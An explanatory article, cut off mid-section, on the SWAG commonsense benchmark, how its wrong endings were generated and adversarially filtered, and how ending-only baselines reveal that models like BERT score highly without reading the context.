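# How models answer SWAG without reading the context, and what that says about commonsense benchmarks

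## The SWAG task, its early scores and the problem of annotation artifacts

SWAG (Situations With Adversarial Generations) is a multiple-choice test of common sense for computer programs that process language. Each question gives the opening of a short description of a scene and four possible continuations, and the program has to pick the most likely one. *SWAG* (Zellers, Bisk and colleagues, 2018) introduced the test as a benchmark, a fixed set of questions with known answers that researchers use to compare their systems. At its release in August 2018, the best system answered about 59% of the questions correctly, against 88% for a small panel of people. By October, a new system from Google had reached 86%.

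In *HellaSwag*, Zellers, Holtzman and colleagues (2019) deleted the opening of every SWAG description and trained the same Google system on the four candidate endings alone. It still got about three quarters of the questions right. Since the system never saw the scene, it could not have answered those questions by working out what would happen next.

### One question in full

The first example in the SWAG paper, which the press later picked up, is about a pianist.

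| Part | Text |
|---|---|
| Sentence *s* | On stage, a woman takes a seat at the piano. |
| Noun phrase *n* | She |
| Ending *v1* | sits on a bench as her sister plays with the doll. |
| Ending *v2* | smiles with someone as the music plays. |
| Ending *v3* | is in the crowd, watching the dancers. |
| Ending *v4* | nervously sets her fingers on the keys. |

The right answer is *v4*. The sentence *s* and the noun phrase *n*, which opens a second sentence, form the *context*. The four verb phrases are the *endings*, and exactly one of them counts as correct. A human reader can easily choose it, because someone who sits down at a piano on a stage is about to play. Ending *v1* introduces a sister and a doll that the context doesn't mention, and *v3* moves the woman from the stage into the audience. Ending *v2* is more plausible, but a pianist who has just sat down is more likely to reach for the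 keys than to smile at someone while music is already playing.

SWAG is built from video captions. One source, ActivityNet Captions, covers about 20,000 YouTube clips of activities such as gymnastics or guitar playing. The other, the Large Scale Movie Description Challenge (LSMDC), has 128,000 film captions taken from scripts and audio descriptions. Zellers and colleagues took pairs of consecutive captions and used a parser, a program that identifies a sentence's grammatical structure, to cut the second caption after its opening noun phrase. The rest of that caption, as a person originally wrote it, is the *found ending*. It makes a good answer because it describes what actually came next. For films, they dropped pairs more than 25 seconds apart, since neighbouring captions can describe quite separate events. They never used the videos themselves, so the task is text-only.

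A language model wrote candidates for the three wrong endings, called *distractors*. A procedure called adversarial filtering then selected the ones that simple classifiers could not distinguish from real endings by style.

SWAG has 113,557 questions, 51,439 from ActivityNet and 62,118 from LSMDC. About 73,000 are for training, 20,000 for validation (checking a system while its makers are still adjusting it) and 20,000 for the final test. In the validation and test sets, the found ending is always the right answer. The training set can also include questions whose right answer is a machine-written ending that a crowd worker ranked above the found one. Each question has four endings, so random guessing is right 25% of the time.

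### How a model of 2018 chose an ending

SWAG belongs to a family of tasks called *natural language inference*. In the standard form, a system is given two sentences, a premise and a hypothesis, and decides whether the premise entails the hypothesis, contradicts it, or does neither. In SWAG, the correct ending only has to be the continuation a sensible person would expect, even if the context doesn't entail it. Sitting at a piano, for example, doesn't guarantee nervous fingers.

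The systems that did best on SWAG all started from a *pretrained language model*, a program that has learned to predict words from the words around them. Pretraining means training the model to do this on a large amount of ordinary text before training it on the task itself. The text needs no labels because it already contains the words the model has to predict.

Two such models, ELMo and Google's BERT, dominated 2018. ELMo combined a language model that runs from left to right with another that runs from right to left. Researchers fed its output, as fixed features, into a separate network designed for the task. For SWAG, the best choice was ESIM, a network from earlier work on natural language inference. In *BERT*, Devlin, Chang and colleagues (2018) selected 15% of the word pieces in each passage, masked most of them, and trained the network to recover the originals, using books (800 million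 words) and English Wikipedia (2.5 billion). They also trained it to tell whether one sentence followed another in a document or had been picked at random from elsewhere, a task similar to SWAG's.

BERT also differed from ELMo in how it met the task. In *fine-tuning*, researchers keep the pretrained network, add a very small output layer, and go on training every parameter on labelled examples. For SWAG the procedure runs as follows. Devlin and colleagues built four sequences from each question, each of them the context followed by one ending. The network turns sequence *i* into a list of numbers, the vector C*ᵢ*. A second vector *w*, the only new part, converts C*ᵢ* into a single score by a dot product, and a softmax turns the four scores into probabilities:

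p*ᵢ* = exp(*w* · C*ᵢ*) / Σ*ⱼ* exp(*w* · C*ⱼ*)

The model's answer is the ending with the highest probability. Training adjusts *w* and all of BERT's parameters to raise the probability of the correct ending. Three passes through the training set were enough.

The network scores each ending in a separate sequence and compares the scores only in the last step. Even without the context, the formula can still be used to compute four scores and choose an ending.

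### The scores, and what people took them to mean

| Who or what answered | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| Random guessing | 25.0 |
| ESIM with GloVe, an older kind of word representation | 52.7 |
| ESIM with ELMo, best system at release | 59.2 |
| OpenAI's GPT, fine-tuned | 78.0 |
| BERT-Large, fine-tuned | 86.3 |
| One crowd worker | 82.8 |
| One expert | 85.0 |
| Five crowd workers, majority vote | 88 |

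The first three rows and the human scores come from Zellers and colleagues, and the GPT and BERT scores come from Devlin and colleagues. The systems answered the whole test set, but the people answered only 100 questions, and the "expert" was Zellers. With a sample of 100, the panel's 88% has a standard error of about three points, so BERT's 86.3% is hard to separate from it statistically. BERT also scored higher than the single worker and the expert, so "near-human" is a fair description of its score. *CODAH* (2019), which introduced a different commonsense test, reports a separate run of both models on SWAG's validation set, with 84.2% for BERT and 80.2% for GPT, so BERT's high score did not depend on Google's own set-up.

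BERT had already matched human performance on SWAG by the time Zellers and colleagues presented the task at a conference in Brussels that opened on 31 October 2018.

In *Finally, a machine that can finish your sentence*, published in the *New York Times* on 19 November, Metz opened with the woman at the piano. Metz wrote that BERT had answered the questions "just as well as humans did", though it had not been built for the test. Oren Etzioni, who ran the Allen Institute for Artificial Intelligence, the laboratory behind SWAG, agreed that BERT had passed but thought machines were still a long way from human common sense. Gary Marcus, a psychologist at New York University, thought they were also a long way from understanding ordinary prose as humans do.

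Etzioni's caution needed justification, though, because the scores appeared to contradict it. People answer SWAG questions using what they know about pianos, stages and audiences. BERT answers nearly as many correctly, so one could infer that it has nearly as much of that knowledge, or can at least use it nearly as well. Zellers and colleagues pose this inference as a question in the HellaSwag paper: "Does this mean that machines can perform human level commonsense inference?"

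A high score demonstrates common sense only if there is no other practical way to get the answers. If the questions can be answered in some easier way, a system could score as well as a person while sharing very little of the person's knowledge. Human scores would not reveal this problem, because people who find a question easy have no reason to look for another method, whereas training pushes a program toward any method that lowers its error.

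### What the hypotheses gave away in SNLI

Researchers had already found shortcuts of this kind in two well-known datasets. Roy Schwartz, who co-wrote the SWAG paper, also co-wrote a study of each.

SNLI, the Stanford Natural Language Inference dataset, has about 550,000 pairs of premise and hypothesis. Each premise was the caption of a photograph. Crowd workers read the caption and were asked to write three new sentences: one that was definitely true given the caption, one that might be true, and one that was definitely false. *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data* (Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues, 2018) gives an example in which the caption describes a woman selling bamboo sticks and talking to two men on a loading dock. For the true sentence, a worker wrote "There are at least three people on a loading dock." The sentence that might be true said she was selling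 the sticks "to help provide for her family", and the false one said she "is not taking money for any of her sticks".

Each sentence fits its label, but workers who write for many captions fall into habits, and the habits differ by label. For true sentences, they replace a specific word with a general one (*animal* for *dog*, *instrument* for *guitar*) or an exact number with a vague one. For possible sentences, they add a purpose or an adjective and write at greater length. For false sentences, they use *no*, *nobody* or *never*, and they often mention cats, probably because so many of the photographs were of dogs. Some of these habits may come from the instructions, where the example answers for a caption about two dogs in a field included "animals outdoors" and a puppy running "to catch a stick".

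Gururangan and colleagues named these patterns *annotation artifacts*. An annotation artifact is a regularity that the making of a dataset leaves behind and that predicts the right answer without the skill being tested. In the simplest case a single word does the predicting. Poliak, Naradowsky and colleagues (2018), in *Hypothesis Only Baselines in Natural Language Inference*, measured this with the share of a word's occurrences that fall under a given label:

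p(label | word) = count(word, label) / count(word)

If a word has no bearing on the label, these shares match the overall mix of labels, which is about a third each in SNLI. The closer a share is to 1, the better the word alone predicts that label. But few sentences contain a word that predicts the label perfectly. Gururangan and colleagues found that even the most predictive words were not very frequent, and concluded that the artifacts were many and varied.

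Researchers can measure how much these artifacts together give away the answer with a *partial-input baseline*, a model trained and tested on only part of each item. For SNLI, Gururangan and colleagues trained fastText, a simple classifier that treats a text as an unordered collection of words and word pairs, on the hypotheses without the premises. It labelled 67.0% of the test set correctly, compared with 34.3% for always guessing the most common label. On MultiNLI, a successor with more varied sources, it scored 53.9% and 52.3% on the two test sets, compared with about 35% for the most common label. Poliak and colleagues, working separately and with a neural network, got 69.0% on SNLI. They tried ten datasets and beat the most-common-label guess on six, with the largest relative gains on the two where people had written the hypotheses on request.

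An accuracy of 67% without the premise is alarming, because whether a hypothesis follows from a premise should depend on the premise. The figure alone doesn't show what the classifier learned. Poliak and colleagues suggested that a model without the premise might be relying on background knowledge about the world, which they thought arguably legitimate, or on statistical accidents of the dataset. The vocabulary of SNLI hypotheses points mostly to accidents. For example, hypotheses that mention cats tend to be labelled as contradictions, and no fact about the world explains why.

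The pattern has persisted through several generations of models, and crowd workers are not its only source. *Hypothesis-only Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Natural Language Inference* (2024) tested hypotheses written by large language models instead. A BERT classifier trained on human-written SNLI hypotheses scored 72% on other human-written hypotheses and 88% on hypotheses from GPT-4, so the patterns in the two sets were similar enough for the same classifier to exploit both. *Product-of-Experts Training Reduces Dataset Artifacts in Natural Language Inference* (2026) still lists "not", "nobody", "no" and "never" as the leading signs of a contradiction in SNLI.

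### Story endings without the story

The other precedent is closer to SWAG in form. *A Corpus and Cloze Evaluation for Deeper Understanding of Commonsense Stories* (Mostafazadeh, Chambers and colleagues, 2016) introduced the Story Cloze Test, in which a system reads the first four sentences of an everyday story and chooses between two final sentences. In one item, a student named Karen goes to a concert with her new roommate and has a wonderful time. The right ending is "Karen became good friends with her roommate", and the wrong one is "Karen hated her roommate."

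They had the same worker write both endings for a story, so that differences between authors could not reveal the answer, and required each ending to make sense by itself. They also tried to solve the test with shallow methods. One ignored the story and chose the ending whose event had more search engine hits; it scored 52.0%, about chance. Their best model, a neural network that compared story and ending, scored 58.5%, while people scored 100%. Based on these results, they wrote that any model that did well would be "demonstrating some level of deeper story understanding".

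A year later, Schwartz, Sap and colleagues (2017) reported in *The Effect of Different Writing Tasks on Linguistic Style* that a simple logistic regression classifier did well at telling right endings from wrong ones without the stories. It used the length of an ending, short runs of characters, and short runs of words in which part-of-speech tags replaced the nouns, verbs, adjectives and adverbs, removing much of the content. Wrong endings were slightly shorter than right ones (8.47 words against 8.75), with fewer pronouns and more negative language, such as "hates". People seem to write differently when asked for an ending that does not fit.

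Each of these differences is small. Given one ending at a time, the classifier correctly labelled it right or wrong only 64.5% of the time. But each test item has two endings, one of which is right, so the classifier only needs to rank them, and this raised its accuracy to 72.4%, 2.3 points below the best published system at the time. Zheng Cai, Lifu Tu and Kevin Gimpel had meanwhile reached 72.5% in *Pay Attention to the Ending* (2017) with a different model that also used only the endings. When Schwartz and colleagues added the output of a language model that did have the story, their accuracy rose by less than three points, to a new record of 75.2%.

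Better models scored higher with the endings alone as well as with the whole stories. *Discriminative Sentence Modeling for Story Ending Prediction* (2019) reports that BERT reached 80.6% accuracy with only the endings and 90.1% with the whole story. On a revised version of the test, it scored 69.1% and 82.0%, so the revision substantially reduced the problem but left much of it in place.

The Story Cloze Test also shows that a low score on a partial-input baseline proves only that the particular model found no clues to the answer, whereas a high score proves that there are some. A search-engine method found no clues in the endings in 2016, but a style classifier found many in the same endings in 2017.

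Crowd workers wrote the wrong answers in both SNLI and the Story Cloze Test, and in both datasets their writing style helped reveal which answers were wrong. For SWAG, Zellers and colleagues therefore generated the wrong endings with a language model and filtered them to reduce stylistic cues. They reported that fastText, which scored 67.0% on SNLI, scored only 29.0% on SWAG, four points above chance. That was a real improvement on SNLI, but fastText is a weak detector of such cues, and weak detectors had also missed them in the Story Cloze Test.

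## How adversarial filtering was meant to remove the artifacts

Language models also write in recognisable patterns, so using one in place of crowd workers did not by itself remove artifacts. Zellers and colleagues therefore had the model write far more wrong endings than each question needed, then used adversarial filtering to discard the ones that were easiest to recognise. The language model is called the *generator*, and the classifier used to detect its endings is called the *discriminator*.

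Builders of earlier sentence-completion tests had screened their wrong answers with fixed rules based on how probable each one was under a language model. Zellers and colleagues tried something similar before turning to adversarial filtering, but found that models could still use artifacts to pick the right answers.

### Writing 1,023 wrong endings for each context

The generator was an LSTM (long short-term memory network), a neural network that processes a text one word at a time and carries forward a summary of the words so far. Zellers and colleagues trained it on pairs of sentences from a collection of books, and then on pairs of captions from SWAG's two video sources. The usual measure of such a model is *perplexity*, which for a text of *T* words is

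perplexity = exp( −(1/*T*) Σ*ₜ* log p(*wₜ* | *w₁* … *wₜ₋₁*) )

A model has low perplexity when it gives high probability to the words that actually come next. The finished generator had a perplexity of 31.2 on captions held out from training, so on average it was as uncertain about the next word as if it were choosing among about 31 equally likely words. More complicated networks overfitted the captions and did no better.

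For each context, the generator wrote 1,023 different endings of at most 25 words or punctuation marks. Zellers and colleagues divided the captions into five parts and trained five copies of the generator, so that no copy had been trained on the found endings of the contexts it completed. They also avoided beam search, a common generation method that looks for the most probable whole sentence, because it produces endings with unusually low perplexity, and a classifier could have identified them by that alone.

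The endings tended to stay on topic but make little physical sense. One ending for a man pouring raw egg batter into a pan was "stirs the dough into a kite". A person rejects this at once, but the words are ordinary and the grammar is sound, so a classifier that looks only at style has less evidence that it is wrong.

### What it means for a dataset to be adversarial

The definition in the SWAG paper starts from a classifier *f* with adjustable parameters θ and a dataset *D* of *N* items, each an input *xᵢ* with a label *yᵢ*. *L* is the loss, a number that grows as the classifier's answers get worse. Hide item *i*, fit the classifier to all the others, and call the resulting parameters θ*ᵢ*:

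θ*ᵢ* = the θ that minimises *L*(*f* with θ, *D* without item *i*)

Then measure the loss on the hidden item, and average over all the items:

*I*(*D*, *f*) = (1/*N*) Σ*ᵢ* *L*(*f* with θ*ᵢ*, item *i*)

A dataset is *adversarial with respect to f* if this average is expected to be high, meaning that what *f* learns from most of the dataset does not help it with the rest, even though both parts come from the same source. For instance, if wrong endings tended to be short, *f* would learn that from the other items and apply it to the hidden one, so *I* would be low.

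The definition applies only to a particular classifier *f*, and it does not require the labels to be right. A dataset labelled by coin flips would be adversarial for every classifier, since there would be nothing to learn. This is also a practical worry. In *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair*, Phang, Chen and colleagues (2021) applied a later variant of the method, which deletes whole questions, to four existing datasets. The remaining questions included a disproportionate share of those on which human annotators disagreed. A high *I* is therefore useful only with an independent check that people can still find the answer, which SWAG had.

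### The replacement rule

Each context came with one found ending, *x⁺*, and 1,023 generated ones, *x⁻₁* to *x⁻₁₀₂₃*. The aim was to choose a set *A* of nine generated endings for every context so that *I* came out as high as possible. Trying all the combinations is hopeless, because a single context allows about 3 × 10²¹ sets of nine, and the best set for one context depends on the sets chosen for the others. Zellers and colleagues improved the sets a little at a time instead:

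1. Split the contexts at random, 80% for training and 20% for testing.
2. Train the discriminator on the 80% to score found endings above generated ones.
3. For each context in the 20%, mark as easy every distractor in *A* that scores below the found ending.
4. Swap two of the easy distractors for endings outside *A* that score higher than the ones they replace.

They then drew a new random split, retrained the discriminator, and repeated the process until its accuracy stopped falling. *A* always holds nine distractors, and the other 1,014 endings are kept in reserve. The split matters because a discriminator can memorise the items it trains on. Its scores on the other 20% reflect only patterns that carry over from one context to another, such as annotation artifacts.

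In symbols, steps 3 and 4 are

*A*ᵉᵃˢʸ = { *j* ∈ *A* : *f*(*x⁺*) > *f*(*x⁻ⱼ*) }

replace *j* ∈ *A*ᵉᵃˢʸ with some *m* ∉ *A* for which *f*(*x⁻ₘ*) > *f*(*x⁻ⱼ*)

This example shows one iteration on a single context, with three distractors in reserve and four in *A* instead of nine. The context, endings and scores are invented. The context is "A man cracks two eggs into a bowl. He".

| Ending | Discriminator's score | Before | After |
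|---|---|---|---|
| beats them with a fork. (found ending) | 0.62 | right answer | right answer |
| *a*: egg the bowl with a egg. | 0.08 | in *A* | out |
| *b*: is the man and the of the. | 0.21 | in *A* | out |
| *c*: pours the fork into a pan. | 0.55 | in *A* | in *A* |
| *d*: folds the eggs over his shoulder. | 0.58 | in *A* | in *A* |
| *e*: stirs the bowl into a spoon. | 0.71 | reserve | in *A* |
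| *f*: takes a bowl from the eggs. | 0.48 | reserve | in *A* |
| *g*: eggs the eggs. | 0.05 | reserve | reserve |

Before the swap, the found ending has the highest score, so the discriminator answers correctly. All four distractors score below 0.62 and are easy. The rule does not specify which two to replace. In this example, *e* replaces *a* and *f* replaces *b*, the two lowest-scoring distractors. Ending *g* scores lower than everything in *A*, so it cannot replace anything. After the swap, *e* outscores the found ending and the discriminator gets the question wrong, though a person would still choose the fork.

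Ending *f* scores 0.48, less than the found ending, but it still qualifies under the rule because 0.48 is more than 0.21. Zellers and colleagues write that the discriminator misclassifies the incoming endings, but their formula only requires each to be harder than the one it replaces. The difference probably matters little over many rounds, since *f* stays easy and can be replaced the next time this context falls in the 20%.

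The published accuracy curve covers about 140 iterations. Each context was in the test portion in about one iteration in five, so the filter revised a typical set of nine endings about 28 times, making at most 56 swaps in total.

### Four models of style

An adversarial filter removes only what its discriminator can detect. For SWAG's discriminator, Zellers and colleagues combined four small models chosen to pick up stylistic features that should have no bearing on what happens next in a video.

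One of the filtering models was a multilayer perceptron, a simple neural network, which took a short list of numbers as input. The numbers were the lengths of the context and the ending, four perplexities, and the probability of the ending's last word. A forward language model gave the perplexity of the context alone and of the ending given the context, and a backward one gave the perplexity of the ending alone and of the context given the ending. The last word's probability was included because some generated endings hit the length limit and broke off mid-phrase. With these inputs, the model could detect endings that were too predictable, too odd, too long or cut short.

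Another classifier, a *bag-of-words* model, averaged the word vectors of the second sentence (the noun phrase and the ending), ignoring word order. It could detect words that the generator used more or less often than people do. A convolutional network (CNN) processed the same sentence in windows of two to five words, so it could detect stock phrases and clumsy joins between neighbouring words.

The last model was an LSTM that saw only the 100 most common words, with every other word replaced by its part of speech, such as noun or verb. This removed most of the content but still let the model detect a sentence's grammatical structure. One member of the SWAG team had already helped expose this clue in the Story Cloze Test, where Schwartz and colleagues used a similar substitution.

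Another small network combined the four models' outputs into one score. The discriminator's accuracy started at about 60%. Zellers and colleagues do not state what chance was at this stage, but with nine distractors and one found ending it would be 10%, so the unfiltered endings contained strong clues about which one was found. By the end, accuracy was close to chance.

To save computing time, the first 100 iterations of filtering used only the perplexity and length model. The combined accuracy of all four models did not fall during those iterations, and dropped substantially only once the other three models joined the filter. The endings that got past the first model still had telltale words, phrases and grammar. SWAG's construction therefore includes a small example of distractors that were hard for one discriminator but easy for a broader one.

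The filter did work on the artifacts it targeted. Zellers and colleagues looked for words in SWAG that still predicted the answer, using the word-by-word measure that Poliak and colleagues had applied to SNLI. The strongest predictors were rare. "Dotted" predicted a right ending 77% of the time and "similar" a wrong one 81% of the time, but their weighted counts were only about 10 and 16 in a dataset with more than 450,000 different endings.

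SWAG's filtering deliberately left in one kind of clue, events that are improbable whatever came before, such as riding a horse using a hose. The SWAG paper notes that a broad definition of annotation artifacts might include these, but its approach "erred more conservatively and only filtered based on style". The paper's error analysis gives an idea of how many clues remained. Crowd workers looked at 100 validation questions that the best system of the time had answered wrongly, and explained why the right ending was better than the one the system chose. In 53.7% of the reasons, the right ending fitted the context better. In another 14.4%, the wrong ending was implausible regardless of context, and in 18.1% it was malformed in grammar or meaning. Nearly a third of the reasons therefore did not depend on the context, even for distractors that had misled the best system.

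### The check by people

A filter that keeps endings a classifier mistakes for real ones will sometimes keep endings that would make good captions, so crowd workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk checked every question. Each worker saw the context, presented as a caption missing its last phrase, and six possible endings, made up of the found ending and five of the nine that had survived the filter. The worker chose the best and second-best endings and labeled each ending: *likely* if it completed the caption reasonably, *unlikely* if it sounded ridiculous or impossible, and *gibberish* if it hardly counted as an English sentence. In the instructions' example, someone sits on a fence and points out horses. "Is shown riding a horse" was likely and the best ending, "rides a horse using a hose" was unlikely, and ", the horse in a plaza field" was gibberish.

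| Workers' judgement | Found endings (%) | Generated endings (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Likely | 80.3 | 33.3 |
| Unlikely | 19.0 | 57.5 |
| Gibberish | 0.7 | 9.1 |
| Best of the six | 53.5 | 9.3 |
| Second best | 20.2 | 15.9 |
| Neither | 26.3 | 74.8 |

People clearly preferred the real endings, though by less than one might expect. Workers rated a third of the machine-written endings as likely. Each worker saw five of these, each with a 9.3% chance of being chosen as best, so in about 46% of cases the worker preferred a machine-written ending to what had really happened in the video. This is partly because the endings come from captions, and almost anything can happen next in a film.

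The workers also agreed with each other only moderately. Two workers agreed 72% of the time on which endings were best or second best, and 64% of the time on the three labels. Krippendorff's alpha, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.43 for the first and 0.39 for the second. After the first 1,000 questions, Zellers and colleagues considered this agreement high enough to give each of the remaining 112,000 to a single worker. They used a screening task to choose the workers and later dropped anyone who placed the found ending in the top two less than 55% of the time. The whole dataset cost $23,000, or about 20 cents a question. Having only one worker check most questions may be part of the reason why a panel of five people later matched the answer key on only 88% of questions.

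These judgements decided which questions entered the dataset. If the worker ranked the found ending best or second best, which happened 73.7% of the time, it became the right answer. The distractors came from the generated endings that were not gibberish and that the worker had not ranked in the top two. Contexts that failed could go back to another worker with new candidates. When four distractors were left, as in 62% of questions, Zellers and colleagues set aside the one the worker had judged most likely.

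People therefore made the final selection of distractors after the filter had finished, and they favoured the less plausible ones. The filter could not prevent this step from bringing some artifacts back. Zellers and colleagues tested for one of them, length, and found that always choosing the shortest ending was right 27.0% of the time, two percentage points above chance.

Some training questions also have a machine-written right answer because of this check. When a worker put a generated ending first and the found ending second, the generated one was evidently a good continuation, so Zellers and colleagues used it as the right answer to an additional question with the same context. They did this only for training, because pairs of questions that share a context could bias the validation and test sets. SWAG has 25,618 of these questions, in which all four endings come from the generator.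 They make up about 35% of the 73,546 training questions in the copy of the dataset hosted on Hugging Face.

In the validation and test sets, however, only the three wrong endings come from the generator, so a system that could recognise machine-written text perfectly would score 100% without understanding the situations described. The filter was the only obstacle to this strategy.

### How far the guarantee reaches

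When adversarial filtering succeeds, it guarantees that models like the discriminator, trained on these endings, will do little better than chance at finding the right one. *Adversarial Filters of Dataset Biases* (Le Bras, Swayamdipta and colleagues, 2020) makes this dependence on the type of model explicit for the later variant that deletes whole questions. It defines a dataset's bias as the best accuracy on unseen items that a given family of models can reach from a given set of features, so the same dataset can have a different bias for another family or other features.

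Le Bras and colleagues demonstrated this with artificial data. They arranged points in concentric circles on a plane and labeled each point by its circle. No straight line separates such circles, so a linear classifier fails where a nonlinear one succeeds. They then gave 75% of the points extra numbers that revealed their labels, and the linear classifier succeeded too. Filtering removed most of these points. Afterwards the linear classifier did poorly again, but the nonlinear one could still solve the task.

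That experiment had the desired outcome because the nonlinear classifier was using the circles, which were the real structure of the problem. With SWAG, a stronger model that does well on the filtered questions may have understood the scenes, or it may have found artifacts that four small models of style could not represent, and the filter gives no way to tell which.

There was reason to expect artifacts of the second kind. *WinoGrande* (Sakaguchi, Le Bras and colleagues, 2019), a commonsense benchmark from the same laboratory, warned that a discriminator may learn general differences between machine and human text when a test is filled with a language model's output. People wrote its questions instead. *PerCoR* (2025), a Persian sentence-completion benchmark, avoids the problem by using real completions from other items as distractors, so every option has the same kind of origin. Even so,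 *PerCoR* states that its adversarial selection makes the questions harder but does not guarantee the quality of the dataset.

Bowman and Dahl (2021), in *What Will it Take to Fix Benchmarking in Natural Language Understanding?*, object to adversarial filtering more generally. They accept that it can remove examples that are easy because of trivial artifacts, but deny that the remaining examples are therefore a valid test of ability. They also object that a filter can discard examples of whatever the discriminator already does well, including skills that the task needs. This second objection applies less to SWAG than to methods that discard whole questions, because SWAG's filter changed the distractors and kept the contexts. The first applies in full, and better discriminators have not resolved it. Ovcharov (2026), in *Gated Against One Model, Open to the Next*, filtered a bank of legal exam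 questions until the filtering model did worse than chance from the options alone, but a stronger model still answered about half of them correctly that way.

Zellers and colleagues did not claim to have removed every artifact. The project's web page describes SWAG as "robust against simple stylistic baselines", which is roughly what the procedure can support. They noted in the paper that their discriminators were purely stylistic and focused on the second sentence, so "subtle artifacts still likely remain in our dataset". They suspected that systems built on ELMo were already using some of these artifacts, and proposed running the filter again as better language models and discriminators appeared. They did so within a year, using BERT as the discriminator, and BERT's accuracy on endings from SWAG's own generator levelled off at about 75%.

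## The ending-only test and its results

A direct way to find out what adversarial filtering left behind is to take the finished dataset, withhold the context, and see how well a model can still choose. The ending-only test does this in four steps:

1. Delete the context from every question, both in the training set and in the set used for scoring. Keep the four endings and the label that marks the right one.
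2. Take a fresh copy of the model, with its pretraining but without any training on SWAG.
3. Fine-tune it on the shortened training questions.
4. Score it on the shortened held-out questions, and compare the result with that of a full-input model, which is the same kind of model trained and tested on whole questions.

The ending-only test requires only a small change to BERT's input. BERT normally reads the context, a marker that separates the two texts, and one ending. The test removes the context and the marker, and the model processes the ending as before.

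The model has to be trained anew on endings alone. If researchers deleted the contexts only at test time, a model fine-tuned on whole questions might score low because the format was unfamiliar, not because the endings held too few clues. Training on endings alone gives the model a chance to learn whatever in them predicts the answer. The drawback is that the test involves two separate networks. It measures what one kind of model can extract from the endings, but the full-input model may have learned something else.

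### Three versions of the test

Researchers have differed over whether to delete both parts of a SWAG context, the sentence *s* and the noun phrase *n*, or only the sentence. Zellers and colleagues tried both in the SWAG paper. In *How Reasonable are Common-Sense Reasoning Tasks*, Trichelair, Emami and colleagues (2019) tested BERT with "only the four successors", which could mean with or without the noun phrase.

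| Version | What the model reads for the pianist's right ending | Where it appears |
|---|---|---|
| Verb phrase only | nervously sets her fingers on the keys. | SWAG paper |
| Whole second sentence | She nervously sets her fingers on the keys. | SWAG paper, HellaSwag paper |
| Four successors as given | One of the two above | Trichelair and colleagues |

The HellaSwag paper's well-known result for BERT without the context is for the whole second sentence, not just the verb phrase that ends it. Zellers and colleagues call this version "Ending Only" and describe it as "just the endings", but the example input in their appendix, for a question about a woman trying to bathe a dog, is "She gets the dog wet, then it runs away again", which includes the word "She" from the context.

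It is less clear which version Trichelair and colleagues used. They write that they remove "the context sentence", and they call the four candidates "succeeding sentences", which suggests that they kept the noun phrase that begins the second sentence. But their example, about someone lifting a piñata, puts "The pinata" on the same line as the context and lists four verb phrases under it. It seems more likely that the models saw the whole second sentence, but they don't say.

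The noun phrase is the same for all four endings, so it cannot favour one by itself, but it can help in combination with a verb phrase. In one SWAG question, a woman is blow-drying a dog, and one possible ending for the sentence beginning "The dog" is "washes her face with the shampoo". That phrase is ordinary on its own but odd with "The dog" as its subject. A model that reads the whole second sentence therefore has a little information about the scene, and some of its accuracy may come from that.

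### The accuracies

The original SWAG paper included ending-only results in the same table as the 59.2% score that made the benchmark look hard. The table below lists the main ones with the two later results for BERT.

| Model | What it read without the context | Ending-only accuracy (%) | Full-input accuracy (%) | Questions scored |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ESIM with GloVe | Second sentence | 35.1 | 52.7 | Test |
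| LSTM with ELMo | Verb phrase | 42.9 | 50.6 | Test |
| LSTM with ELMo | Second sentence | 46.7 | 50.6 | Test |
| ESIM with ELMo | Second sentence | 45.7 | 59.2 | Test |
| BERT, size not stated | Four successors | 70.0 | 80.9 | Not stated |
| BERT-Large | Second sentence | 74.8 | 86.7 | Validation |

The first four rows come from the SWAG paper, the fifth from Trichelair and colleagues, and the last from the HellaSwag paper. ESIM has no verb-phrase result because it needs two texts to compare. In the second-sentence version, Zellers and colleagues gave it the noun phrase as one text and the verb phrase as the other.

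The text of the SWAG paper differs slightly from its table. The text gives 43.6% for the best ending-only model, LSTM with ELMo, but this is its validation score; it scored 42.9% on the test set. The text also reports a 3.1-point gain from adding the noun phrase, apparently calculated by subtracting the validation score of 43.6% from the test score of 46.7%. Within the test set, the noun phrase added 3.8 points to this model's score, about as much as the 3.9 points then added by the entire first sentence.

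The four SWAG rows are for models trained only on questions whose right answer was a found ending. Zellers and colleagues also trained each model with the extra questions in which a machine wrote all four endings. This had a small effect, lowering the ELMo models' scores in the ending-only tests by between 0.6 and 0.9 points. One might expect the extra questions to weaken an ending-only model that relied on telling human from machine text, because doing so is no help when a machine wrote every ending.

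The results depend heavily on the model. Given only the verb phrase and trained on the same questions, fastText scored 26.9%, an LSTM with GloVe scored 31.8%, and an LSTM with ELMo scored 42.9%. The filter worked against models roughly as strong as the four it used, but ELMo could already beat it by a wide margin when SWAG appeared.

The table also shows that the improvements of 2018 were at least as large for models that never received the opening sentence. Replacing GloVe with ELMo inside ESIM raised the score by 6.5 points with the full input and by 10.6 with only the second sentence. On the validation set, ESIM with ELMo scored 59.1% with the context and 46.0% without it, and BERT-Large improved on those scores by 27.6 and 28.8 points.

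BERT may still have been better than ELMo at using a context. BERT-Large had less room to improve, since it already scored 74.8% without the context and a panel of five people scored only 88% with it. Adding the context gained BERT-Large 11.9 points, which removed nearly half of the ending-only model's errors, while the 13.1 points gained by ESIM with ELMo removed about a quarter.

### Why the two BERT results differ

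Both BERT scores in the HellaSwag paper are higher than those of Trichelair and colleagues, by 4.8 points without the context and 5.8 points with it. If both groups used a standard evaluation set, random variation in the choice of questions cannot explain differences this large, because an accuracy near 75% on 20,000 questions has a standard error of about 0.3 points.

Model size probably accounts for most of the difference. BERT came in two sizes, Base with 110 million parameters and Large with 340 million, and Google reported validation scores on SWAG of 81.6% for Base and 86.6% for Large. Zellers and colleagues got 86.7% using Large with Google's training settings. Trichelair and colleagues do not state the size of their model, but their 80.9% is close to Google's score for Base. It is even closer to the 80.6% recorded in *Merge pull request #96 from rodgzilla/multiple-choice-code*, which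 added SWAG to Hugging Face's code for BERT. The 80.6% came from Base with the usual settings of three passes through the training questions, batches of 16 and a learning rate of 0.00002.

The treatment of the noun phrase might also have contributed to the gap, but only in the ending-only test, because a full-input model always gets the noun phrase. If Trichelair and colleagues deleted it, the deletion would account for some of their 4.8-point shortfall without the context, and the smaller model would account for less of it.

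### The share of accuracy recovered

Raw accuracies exaggerate how much an ending-only model achieves, because guessing is right a quarter of the time. A fairer comparison subtracts 25 points from both scores:

share recovered = (ending-only accuracy − 25) / (full-input accuracy − 25)

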